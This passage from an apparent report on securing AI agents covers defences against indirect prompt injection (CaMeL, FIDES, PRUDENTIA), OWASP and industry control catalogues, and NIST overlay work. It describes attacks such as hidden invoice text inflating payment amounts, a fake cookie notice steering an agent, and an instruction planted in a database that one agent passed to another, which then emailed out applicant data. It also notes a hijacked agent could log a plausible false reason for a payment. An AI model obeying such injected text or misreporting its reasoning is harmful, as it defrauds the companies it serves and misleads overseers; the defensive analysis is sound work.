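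How much an agent loses from a fixed plan therefore depends heavily on the job. Li and colleagues give paying a bill as an example of a task that an agent can plan in advance, which involves reading the file and then sending the money. The accounts-payable agent should lose little from a fixed plan. Its main difficulty is that some payment details come from the bill.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the usual comparison for a different reason. Researchers have typically let the undefended agent act freely while requiring the secured agent to finish without any human help. In practice, many companies make an undefended agent ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without a single approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

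| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Undefended, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies only | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA is their improved version of FIDES. It gives the main model the policies, so the model can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. On this measure, security increases what an agent can do alone. This measure is the fairer comparison for a company that already requires approvals, as finance departments usually do. The earlier figures are more relevant to a company willing to let an undefended agent act freely, because they show what it would give up by adding the defense.

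Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking lose the most performance, because a plan has to allow for everything that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and reports keeping up to 57% of the undefended agent's performance when five attempts are allowed at each task. Repeated attempts may be acceptable for changing a font, but not for sending money. On a single attempt, the secured version completed 31 of the 109 tasks that an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, or 28%.

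### False values, wrong branches and handovers

In the Harlow Paper example, the amount came from the invoice. If hidden text makes the quarantined model return £48,000 instead of £4,800, the plan stays the same, the account number is correct and the policy allows the payment. CaMeL works as designed, but the company still overpays by £43,200. A dishonest supplier could do the same without an injection by printing the higher figure on the invoice. The remedy is an ordinary accounting check, in which software compares the amount with the purchase order and sends any mismatch to a person.

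A broader request gives the invoice more influence. If the clerk asks the agent to pay all of the morning's invoices, the agent also takes the suppliers' names from the invoices. A malicious instruction in an invoice could then make the agent pay any other supplier on file, including one the attacker controls.

False data can also determine which part of a plan the agent follows, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so they put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen classified it as genuine, and the agent clicked through to a site the attacker chose. An accounts-payable plan might send invoices above £5,000 to a manager and pay smaller ones directly. An injection that makes a £9,000 invoice look like £900 would bypass the manager, although the company would pay only £900 unless a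 later step read the correct amount.

Handovers between agents can break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted, but pasted them into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and sent the email.

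The fix gives each request separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps outside text out of the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the fix. The 0.2% may understate the danger, since an attacker who knew about the handover between agents could target it. If a company uses one agent to read invoices and another to prepare payments, an assessor has to examine both agents and what passes between them.

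### Human approval

Most of these designs send an action to a person for approval when the software can't establish that it is safe. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would suffer from "dialog fatigue" and learn to click OK as fast as possible. Kolluri and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2016 on people who become desensitised to warnings and approve actions without careful thought. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite a 2017 study of privacy notices in apps to support a similar concern, that annoyed users stop reading. All three studies predate AI agents, so they make fatigue plausible but don't show how often a finance clerk would approve a fraudulent payment.

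One response is to ask for approval less often. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, the agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to approve a document instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval covers them all. But a careless approval also covers any instructions hidden in the email, so this method is poorly suited to invoices from outside the company.

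An attacker may also be able to influence what the approval screen displays. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where each piece of data came from. For a payment, the screen should take the payee, account and amount from the payment itself rather than from the agent's description, and show any difference from the supplier's record. An assessor can test whether the payment software waits for approval, but will find it much harder to establish whether the clerks read what they approve.

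### Sandboxing and outgoing connections

A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only the files, tools and connections an agent needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for every agent, along with tools that do less than the standard versions. For example, the common command `find` locates files but can also run other programs on them, so they would give the agent a tool that only searches. These measures would have done little to limit the accounts-payable agent's riskiest ability, making payments, because the payment tool has to be available inside the sandbox.

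Limits on outgoing connections protect against data theft in particular. Willison recommended in 2023 that assistants with access to private data contact only approved services, and that links and images in their replies be restricted in the same way. Images can leak data without a click because software loads them automatically, as in EchoLeak.

An assessor can read the list of approved destinations and try to connect to one that isn't on it. The assessor also needs to check what the approved services do with the data they receive, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out through one that forwarded requests. If the agent can email any address, an attacker can use email to get around a strict limit on web connections.

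### Agent identity

An agent that logs in with a clerk's account has all the clerk's rights, and the payment system's log can't show whether the clerk or the agent prepared a payment. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems. Authentication establishes which agent is connecting, and authorisation determines what it may do. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish what the agent is authorised to do. Security teams also have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

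NIST is working on the same problem in a blog series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents. The series continued on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The post is voluntary guidance, but NIST's least-privilege control already covers programs as well as people.

For the accounts-payable agent, the payment system could accept only payments that belong to a named clerk's request, stay below a set amount and go to the account on file. An assessor can test these limits without using the language model, by logging in as the agent and attempting a payment that breaks one of them. An identity check alone would not stop a fraudulent payment within the limits, because a hijacked agent still logs in with a valid credential.

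## OWASP and industry control catalogues for agents, 2025 to 2026

OWASP now gives developers much the same advice as the designers of CaMeL and FIDES. Its 2026 list of risks advises them to stop "trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attacker does fool the model. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application security software, quotes this as the list's practical message. An assessor can't check this advice until somebody turns it into requirements, and OWASP has begun to publish those too.

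### Four documents with different jobs

Two of OWASP's documents are lists of risks. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose third version appeared on 4 August 2026, covers models used as one component of an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers models that act through tools, keep memory between sessions and can affect other systems. According to Invicti, the contributors consider neither list complete without the other.

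The agentic list starts with "agent goal hijack", which covers most indirect prompt injection. Other entries cover tool misuse, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. The entry on insecure communication fits the failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues found, in which one agent passed a stranger's text to another as a trusted request.

The third document, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), is a catalogue of requirements that developers and auditors can test. OWASP presents it as the source of detailed controls for the risks on both lists.

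The fourth is the Agent Control Standard. OWASP (2026) announced on 2 September that it had received the standard as a donation and would extend the project's guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement". This means that software checks an agent's actions while the agent is working, as CaMeL's interpreter does before each tool call. An assessor who finds such software still has to read the rules it enforces, as with CaMeL's policies.

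An invoice might contain hidden instructions to pay a different account. The agentic list names this risk, and AISVS provides a statement to check, such as that high-impact actions need human approval. Runtime enforcement software holds the payment until somebody approves it.

OWASP also published a supporting document in June that helps organisations compare their governance of agents with how widely they use them, as Poireault (2026) reports in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*. Another, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. These links help a company find the controls it already has, but they don't establish that those controls are enough. For instance, a crosswalk could reasonably link agent goal hijack to least privilege, but least privilege would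 not stop the accounts-payable agent from paying a criminal.

### First place with few recorded incidents

For the 2026 list, OWASP's contributors checked their votes against incident data for the first time. They collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection came first in both the vote and the final list, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone (see also Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

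The weights made it hard for the data to change first place. Suppose each threat gets a score from 0 to 1 for votes, $V$, and another for incidents, $I$:

$$S = 0.75V + 0.25I.$$

A threat with full marks from the voters and no incidents scores 0.75. A threat with a perfect incident score would need more than two-thirds of the voters' marks to beat it. OWASP may have combined ranks instead of scores, but the vote would outweigh the incident data either way.

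The contributors explain the gap as a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," they write. This is plausible, just as a disease can be rare because most people are vaccinated against it. But the explanation would fit any low count, including one for a threat that criminals ignore.

Invicti goes further and concludes that low incident counts mean the defences are working, but the counts could be low for at least three other reasons. Criminals may rarely try prompt injection because ordinary phishing still works. Victims may not notice it, or may not report it. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many customers use, so a company whose own agent paid a false invoice would have little reason to file an entry. Finally, the people who classify incidents may record an injection by its result. EchoLeak, for example,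 was a prompt injection but also a disclosure of sensitive information, which is second on the list.

ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes the engineer Advait Patel as saying that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. OWASP's explanation depends on how often attackers try and fail, which neither the vote nor the incidents measure.

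Some evidence could separate a threat that effort holds off from one that practitioners overrate:

- **Blocked attempts.** If defences explain the low count, companies' logs should contain many failed injections. Very few attempts would suggest that attackers are not interested yet.
- **Differences between companies.** Poorly defended agents should suffer more successful attacks than well-defended ones that do similar work.
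- **Decoys.** Researchers could publish the email address of an agent with no defences and only fake data to steal. If a year passed without a serious attempt, the case for first place would be much weaker.
- **Tests with the defence removed.** These show how much a particular defence contributes.

Researchers have done much of the last kind of work. The results from CAISI and from Nasr and colleagues make it unlikely that filters and training alone are stopping determined attackers. If effort is keeping the count low, then either most attackers are unskilled or companies are limiting what their agents can do. The results also show that any company that a capable attacker targets is in real danger, however few such attackers there are now.

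So the ranking is a judgement about how bad prompt injection could become, and evidence of how often it happens is still missing. A filter against injections is useful only if people send injections. A check on the account number before each payment also catches the model's own errors, and OWASP's data suggests that those are common. Misinformation, OWASP's heading for wrong or unsupported output, was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and rose from ninth to seventh place. Excessive agency, on which the vote and the incident record largely agreed, rose from sixth to third. A company that thinks OWASP overrates prompt injection therefore still has good reason to limit what its agents can do.

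### What AISVS contains

AISVS 1.0, released in 2026, has 191 requirements in twelve chapters. The chapters range from training data integrity to monitoring, with separate ones on input validation, agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. OWASP modelled AISVS on its older standard for web applications and aimed for requirements that people can implement, test and verify. AISVS leaves governance and risk management to other frameworks.

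Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in production. Level 3 adds advanced controls for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other settings that need protection against sophisticated attacks.

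The accounts-payable agent belongs at level 2 or above because it prepares payments, and level 3 would be safer if the payments are large. Basing the levels on the importance of the system is a sensible way to limit costs, but an attacker's skill doesn't always match that importance. Criminals who can rent teams of AI agents like those in Kurakin and colleagues' tests may use them against ordinary companies.

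An identifier such as v1.0-C9.4.3 gives the version, chapter, section and requirement. The version matters because numbers can change between editions, and under OWASP's rules an identifier without a version refers to the latest edition. A contract that cites only "C9.4.3" could therefore change meaning when volunteers publish a new version, as merchants' obligations could under the 2009 card-industry standard. OWASP reserves major versions for changes to chapters and sections, and uses minor ones to add, remove or materially edit requirements. It locks the folder of each released version and has already opened another for version 1.01. Small fixes get no new version number, so the parties to a contract would be wise to keep a copy of the text they agreed on.

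OWASP also maintains a research wiki with an entry for every AISVS requirement. Each entry describes the attacks that the requirement addresses, the steps and evidence for verifying it, and known gaps, such as immature tools. The wiki is the closest thing AISVS has to NIST's assessment procedures. But it is separate from the standard, so a customer who wants a supplier's assessor to use the wiki should say so in the contract.

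### Five requirements and the accounts-payable agent

Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA, summarises the requirements for agents in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*. Four of the five requirements below come from that summary, and the fifth comes from OWASP's introduction to the standard. The five requirements differ greatly in how much they would hinder an attacker.

**Screening of tool responses.** Software has to check what an MCP tool returns for indirect prompt injection before the text reaches the model. Unlike Australia's ISM-1924, this requirement covers the invoice. An assessor would trace the path from the mailbox to the model to confirm that no invoice can bypass the check, then send test injections. Tracing the path gives a definite answer, but as with filter tests generally, a new injection may get through even if the software catches all the test ones.

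**Human approval for high-impact actions.** The assessor would have the agent prepare a payment and check whether the payment software waits for approval. If it does, and the agent has no other way to pay, no wording in an invoice can release the money without a person. The protection depends on whether the clerk compares the account number with the supplier's record, and on which actions the company counts as high-impact. With a threshold of £10,000, an attacker could still request several payments of £9,000.

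To test authorisation for each tool, the assessor would log in as the agent and call a tool outside its permissions, such as the payroll. A refusal is strong evidence because ordinary software makes the decision. Like least privilege in general, authorisation for each tool limits what a hijacked agent can do, but the agent can still prepare payments.

**Execution budgets and circuit breakers.** A budget limits what an agent can consume in one run, such as time or money, and a circuit breaker stops the run when something goes wrong. An assessor can give the agent a task that never ends and check whether it stops. These controls protect well against injections that make a system useless or run up its bills, but theft can require far fewer resources. In the Harlow Paper example, the job took two lookups, one reading of the invoice and one payment, so a fraudulent payment would fit into any budget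 that allows a genuine one.

Requirement C9.4.3 is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". The assessor would read the schedule, look at the records of past changes and try an old credential to confirm that it fails. Rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. In the Cline case, somebody used a credential eight days after Cline thought it had been cancelled, and rotation within that week would have stopped it from working. But the requirement sets no maximum interval, so a company that changes its credentials every five years could pass. Rotation also doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent has the current credential.

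All five can appear in the same assessment report with the same mark. A supplier that meets 190 of the 191 requirements could still fail the one for human approval. A buyer should give the total little weight and ask which requirements the supplier failed and what its agent can do.

### Catalogues from industry

OWASP's requirements are for any organisation. Other groups have written theirs for particular industries or for one cloud provider's customers, and these differ in how much they leave to the assessor's judgement.

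The most precisely worded controls come from FINOS, a foundation through which banks and technology companies develop open-source software and standards. The development version of its generative AI controls includes an input control with two assessment requirements. The first is that untrusted input, including retrieved documents and tool output, "MUST be validated" before it reaches a model. The second is that if this validation detects a malicious pattern such as prompt injection, the software must block or sanitise the input. Both requirements apply to every class of data, from public to the most restricted.

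The second requirement applies only after a filter detects something, so a filter that detects nothing meets it. The first requirement doesn't prevent this, because it sets no standard for validation. FINOS could fix this by adding a minimum detection rate, but the rate would mean little without a description of the attacks used in the test.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 and has since issued version 1.1. The matrix pairs controls with auditing steps, which differ by type of supplier. *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* is for companies that combine other firms' models and tools into one service. For the control on compliance, the auditor checks, among other things, that contracts pass the original suppliers' obligations on to subcontractors. This is useful because agents often depend on several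 companies. If the firm that sells the accounts-payable agent buys its model from someone else, the auditor can find out whether anybody has to report a newly discovered weakness. The check provides evidence about responsibility, but good contracts do not make an attacker's email less likely to work.

Microsoft's cloud security benchmark gives recommendations to customers who run systems in the cloud. Its second version, released as a preview in late 2025, added a group of controls for AI. They include content filters at several stages, least privilege for the functions an agent can call, human review of critical actions, and continuous red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. Using these controls together is better than relying on any one of them, since a human reviewer can still stop a critical action after the filters have failed.

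Human approval also needs a mechanism, and guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes two for agents built on its Bedrock service. With "user confirmation", the agent pauses before running a particular function and sends the application the function's name and inputs for a person to accept or reject. With "return of control", the agent passes the function call to the application, which controls what happens next. Return of control suits payments better because the application can check the account number against the supplier's record before asking a clerk to approve the payment. In both cases the customer has to build the approval screen, so an assessor has to examine the customer's application even if Amazon's part works as described.

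The middle column of the table lists the measures from the catalogues and guidance. The evidence and tests are ones an assessor could reasonably use for each measure.

| Source | Measure | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINOS | Validate untrusted input, and block or sanitise any injection detected | Code that sends every email and tool result through the check | Send new injections as well as known ones, and count what gets through |
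| Cloud Security Alliance's matrix | Validate input, and set security boundaries for agents | Contracts, settings and records for each supplier's role | Try an action outside the agent's boundary |
| Microsoft's benchmark | Filter content, restrict functions, review critical actions and keep red teaming | List of functions, approval rules and red-team reports | Request a critical action and see whether it waits for a person |
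| AWS | Pause the agent, or return the function call to the application | Agent settings and the application's approval code | Change the account number and see what the clerk's screen displays |

An April 2026 report from the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit known for its catalogue of security controls, calls prompt injection an "inherent" threat to generative AI. The report, announced by CIS (2026), warns that attackers can hide instructions in documents, emails and websites that an AI tool has permission to read, and so steal data, gain access to systems or disrupt operations. A report like this can persuade a finance director to pay for controls, but it does not give an assessor a requirement to assess against.

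These catalogues agree more than their wording suggests. Filtering and limits on actions recur across them, and both are worthwhile. Problems arise when a company may choose between the two, or when a customer assumes that a company that passed on one also passed on the other. A company whose agent can pay any account without approval has weaker protection than one that limits its agent's actions, even if its filter blocks every injection in a test.

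### The AI Exchange and ISO/IEC 27090

The same measures are entering international standards, partly through another OWASP project, the *AI Exchange*. Its contributors continuously revise this 384-page guide to AI security. OWASP said in the 2025 edition that more than 70 selected experts write it, and anyone else can propose changes. The project has partnerships with formal standards bodies, and OWASP says the guide shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the European Union's AI Act.

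ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. The joint committee that maintains ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 developed it and put it to a ballot as a draft international standard in 2025. OWASP already calls it "the global AI security standard", but the home page of OWASP's AI Exchange gives no publication date, so a company that wants to cite it in a contract should check which text is current. Like ISO/IEC 27002, it is guidance, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it.

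An international standard is better suited to lasting controls than to particular detection methods. Years can pass between editions, so a detection method could be obsolete long before the committee removes it. Such methods fit better in a living guide like the Exchange, which OWASP's contributors can change as soon as an attack defeats a technique. Logging and the ability to shut an agent down should last much longer, since they are useful whatever the attacker writes.

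The Exchange is most detailed on these subjects. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging every tool call, with the tool's name and inputs, the identity that called it, and whether a person approved the action. For documents retrieved for a model, the log should contain each passage's identifier, a fingerprint of its content, who added it, and when. An investigator can then trace an injection back to the document that carried it. An assessor can test this by planting an invoice with a harmless instruction and asking the security team to find what caused the agent's next action. The log must be stored where the agent can't alter it.

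Some agents also write out their reasoning. OWASP recommends keeping this text, but warns that it is also model output and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. A hijacked agent could record a plausible reason for paying the wrong account. The tool call is better evidence because the payment system acted on it.

OWASP recommends stopping a misbehaving agent with methods that don't depend on its cooperation, such as cancelling its credentials or cutting off its tools. An assessor can test this by triggering the shutdown mid-task and checking whether a pending payment still goes through. A shutdown limits the damage from a long attack, such as the gradual theft of supplier records, but it will usually come too late to stop a payment that takes seconds.

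Another recommendation is to limit how often each user, account or session can use the model, because many attacks need repeated attempts. This works well against a hostile user, but in an indirect attack the session belongs to the finance clerk and the attacker never logs in. An attacker could send 25 fraudulent invoices, and the activity on the clerk's account would look like a normal morning's work. The company would also have to count suspicious messages by sender, and an attacker can evade that count by using several addresses.

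OWASP also compares its advice with existing standards. It finds that the logging and monitoring controls in ISO/IEC 27002 fully cover this kind of monitoring in principle, but lack details on AI attack patterns. The corresponding text in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, is even more general. A company could therefore pass an audit of its logging with records of who logged in and when, but no record of which invoice led its agent to change a payment.

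## NIST's work on control overlays for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

An overlay could fill gaps like this one, because it can state what a general control means for one kind of system. For example, an overlay for agents could extend a general logging control by requiring the log to identify the documents an agent read before each payment. NIST plans to write an overlay for AI agents, but by early December 2026 it had not published a draft. It had produced three editions of a taxonomy of attacks, the latest still a draft, and an outline of an overlay for a different kind of AI.

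### How the attack taxonomy changed

In the January 2024 edition, NIST (2024) presented indirect prompt injection mainly as a risk of retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. It compared the attack to "decades-old SQL injection attacks". The edition had no section on agents, though one of its examples was an email program that spreads malicious prompts.

NIST listed four kinds of mitigation for indirect injection. Developers could train the model with human feedback, filter instructions out of retrieved text, use another language model to look for attacks, or look for unusual patterns in the model's internal processing. All four are meant to make the model resist an attack or to detect one, and none limits what a hijacked model can do. NIST concluded that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution".

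Willison welcomed the attention to prompt injection but objected that NIST had classed jailbreaking as a type of it. The March 2025 edition uses a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks", for attacks by a hostile user. Its section on agents, less than a page long, warns that a hijacked agent could run an attacker's code or steal data. It also notes that research on agent security was still at an early stage.

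The new advice on mitigations was more useful because it included two measures that still help after the model has failed. Vassilev and colleagues suggested that designers who assume injection is possible could use several models with different permissions, as in Willison's two-model design, and could also let a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

The 2025 edition also explains why a complete fix inside the model is unlikely. It cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. If an agent would pay an unknown account once in a million ordinary runs, training that reduces this to once in a billion still leaves a prompt that works. The result doesn't provide a way to find that prompt, and Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing because it can make an attack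 too expensive for most criminals.

They also warn that a detection model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. If a filter misses 10% of injections and the agent would obey 10% without the filter, only 1% succeed when the two failures are independent, but 10% succeed when both fail on the same injections, so the filter adds no protection.

In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST says its proof supports continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their security. That complicates conformity assessment, because an assessor's report describes a system as it was during the assessment.

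The draft of 9 November 2026, which Hamin wrote with Vassilev and three others, is the first edition to focus on agents. It has a separate index of attacks on agents, which matters for the overlays because each overlay entry lists the taxonomy numbers of the attacks it addresses. The 2025 edition gives indirect prompt injection one number, NISTAML.015, whether the target is a chatbot that summarises a page or an agent that makes payments. The new numbers could still change, as the comment period runs until 18 December.

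### Five use cases and one large assumption

NIST announced the overlay project on 14 August 2025 with a concept paper. The premise, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is that AI systems are "predominantly software" but "introduce different security challenges". NIST therefore decided to adapt SP 800-53 instead of writing a new catalogue. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* notes that many organisations already have SP 800-53 controls in place and people who know how to assess them.

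The project covers five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot that answers staff questions;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data, such as whether a borrower will repay;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents that work together;
- security controls for AI developers.

The concept paper's examples of agents include office copilots and coding assistants, according to DHInsights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025). Both routinely read text from strangers. NIST describes the overlays as a voluntary starting point.

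In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation using any of the overlays has already classed its AI system as moderate-impact, put the whole moderate baseline in place, and set up a working process for managing risk. This keeps the overlays short, because NIST can concentrate on what AI changes, but it also makes them incomplete as lists of protections. A small company that copied the agent overlay into a supplier's contract without the baseline could leave out basic requirements, such as removing the accounts of former staff.

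The assumed baseline may also be too low for some agents. A company whose agent can pay out millions may need the high baseline, and would then have to work out for itself how the overlay fits that baseline. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and said it would revisit it.

### What an overlay entry contains

The January outline is for predictive AI, but NIST proposes the same structure for the whole series. To choose controls, NIST first matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. It then marks the controls that the moderate baseline already includes and tailors the selected controls to the use case.

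Each entry gives the control's number, whether it is in the baseline, the stages of the AI system's life it applies to, and any assumptions. NIST can then fill in blanks, reword the requirement, or add to the control's explanatory text, called the discussion. The entry ends by listing the relevant attacks by number. Most of the attacks in these three examples are forms of poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model or its training data.

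| Field | AC-6, least privilege | RA-5, vulnerability scanning | SI-3(8), detecting unauthorised commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assumption | Access control may be part of an organisation-wide system | Scanning can build on existing processes | Some protection against malicious code may already exist |
| Blank filled in | None | Scan at deployment, after significant changes, and at intervals based on risk | None |
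| Added discussion | Consider separate identities for services, and restrict each to the data it needs | Include AI libraries and model files | Check incoming data for system commands |
| Attacks | Model and data poisoning | Targeted and model poisoning | Model poisoning |

The outline has eleven worked entries like these. NIST adds discussion to all of them and fills in a blank in one, but does not reword any of the requirements. Six are outside the moderate baseline, so selecting them gives an organisation something new to do. The other five mostly give advice on controls it already has.

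This limits what an assessor can enforce, because the discussion in SP 800-53 explains a control and does not add requirements. The AC-6 entry says organisations should "consider" giving each service its own identity, so a company whose services all share one account could still satisfy the eight statements on least privilege. The RA-5 entry is firmer, since an assessor can check for a scan after each significant change. But it lets the organisation choose the interval for regular scans, which the entry was supposed to set.

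The SI-3(8) entry suggests checking incoming data for commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That can work for one of the outline's two example systems, which predicts when machines will need repair. A temperature reading should not contain a command, so software can reject one that does. But the same check would miss an injection worded as a polite request in an invoice.

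The other example system scans job applicants' résumés and predicts who will succeed. Applicants can hide text in a résumé, which might make the predictive model give the wrong score. If the company replaces the model with an agent that also emails candidates, the hidden text could make the agent send out other people's applications. NIST says organisations can combine overlays when they use several types of AI, so this company would need the agent overlay too.

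NIST also lists 48 further candidate controls, and some would suit agents better than others. SI-15, which covers output filtering, could help stop leaks. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This restriction works for factory sensors but not for an accounts-payable agent, which has to read mail from outside.

Neither list includes AC-4, information flow enforcement, although it is one of the controls that researchers connected to the EchoLeak theft. NIST calls the lists incomplete, and its outline treats AC-4 as already in place because the control is in the moderate baseline. The agent overlay should still include it, because most organisations apply AC-4 to connections between networks and would need guidance on how to apply it when a model combines a confidential record with a stranger's email.

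### What exists for agents

NIST plans five documents. The first, IR 8605, is an overview, and the next three cover predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. The last, IR 8605D, covers single agents and groups of agents.

So far NIST has published little more than descriptions of the two agent use cases. It defines agent systems as systems that can make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision, and adds that agents in a group coordinate with each other. Neither description lists any controls, and nothing published yet covers handovers between agents.

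The predictive outline contains a small part of the future agent overlay. Its entry on least privilege lists AI agents among the "non-human identities" that should get only the access they need. Booth develops the same idea in posts on agent identity, but as separate guidance.

NIST has fallen behind its schedule for the overlays. In 2025, it aimed to publish the first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began on 1 October 2025. By January 2026, the target for the overview and the predictive volume was the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended on 30 June. On 2 December 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

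### Requests for help and lessons from incidents

Early in 2026, NIST also asked the public for information on agent security. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, replied on 9 March with three concerns about federal agencies in particular: attackers manipulating agents, failures that spread through connected systems, and a lack of accountability (FDD, 2026).

FDD's first example is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that changes a model's behavior only when it encounters a particular trigger. FDD notes that agencies process huge numbers of public submissions and contractors' documents, any of which could carry a trigger. Prompt injection can arrive in the same documents, but the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model first. An overlay that dealt only with backdoors might focus on where the model came from, but a genuine model can still follow instructions in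 a malicious document.

An overlay could specify controls for the other two concerns. Limits on what one agent can request from another would help contain a failure. Separate identities and complete logs would help establish who was responsible.

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November and covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to security incident response. Other areas for future work include collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, companies that deploy their models, and users.

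Better incident sharing would help explain why OWASP found so few recorded prompt injections, and help NIST decide which controls should come first. But a company can report an injection only if its logs show it happened, so the logging control has to be in place before the statistics can be collected.

### From AI to SI

On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) because of the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Anyone looking for these documents now has to search under both names.

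According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to define super intelligence. That could change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. Agencies do not have to alter documents already issued, so the January outline still uses the term "AI", while the November taxonomy uses "SI".

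In *AI by any other name*, Dickey calls this a terminology challenge for companies' governance programmes. A contract that requires a supplier to follow "NIST's SI overlays" could lead to a dispute over whether the older documents count. Citing each document by its number and date would avoid that.

### Whether NIST is moving too slowly

If NIST keeps to its schedule, it will publish the final agent overlay more than four years after prompt injection was named. Companies already let agents read email and run code, and NIST has scheduled the agent volume last even though agents can do the most damage when an attack succeeds. Australia's catalogue has included specific controls against indirect injection since September 2026. NIST can move faster, since its last minor release of SP 800-53 took less than three months.

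SP 800-53 already covers some of the necessary controls, such as least privilege, information flow and logging. An overlay would mainly have to explain how these controls apply to an agent, and this explanation does not require further research into language models.

The best argument for waiting to write an agent overlay comes from NIST's taxonomy. If NIST had written one in early 2024, it would probably have drawn on the four mitigations in that year's edition of the taxonomy. Adaptive attacks later defeated many defences of this kind, and Australia dropped its perplexity check. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new mitigations often look very powerful until they face an unforeseen attack, and they want designers to try to break their own defences before relying on them.

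Starting with predictive AI also lets NIST settle the entry format on an easier case, so that a mistake in the format isn't repeated in every volume.

These are good reasons to keep particular filters and training methods out of the overlay until they have withstood serious attacks. They may also justify caution about designs such as FIDES, which can prevent an agent from completing many tasks. They are much weaker reasons to delay guidance on permissions, outgoing connections or approval for payments, because a later discovery about filters would not make those limits wrong.

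The overlays are also voluntary, so an early mistake would do less harm than one in a mandatory baseline. NIST could publish a draft of the agent volume that specifies the limits on actions and leaves the section on detection open, then revise it as evidence arrives. Its plan already allows for this, since NIST expects to refine earlier volumes as it learns from later ones. The need for evidence also doesn't explain the whole delay, because the predictive volume is late too and NIST made the schedule depend on resources.

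## How written controls become obligations

NIST's overlays will be voluntary, but voluntary texts can become compulsory, as OWASP's list did when the card industry wrote it into merchants' terms. A law can refer to a standard, a supervisor can ask about it, and buyers can put it in contracts or refuse suppliers that have no certificate. As of late 2026, Europe has the strictest law on the security of AI systems, but its main duties do not yet apply.

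### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

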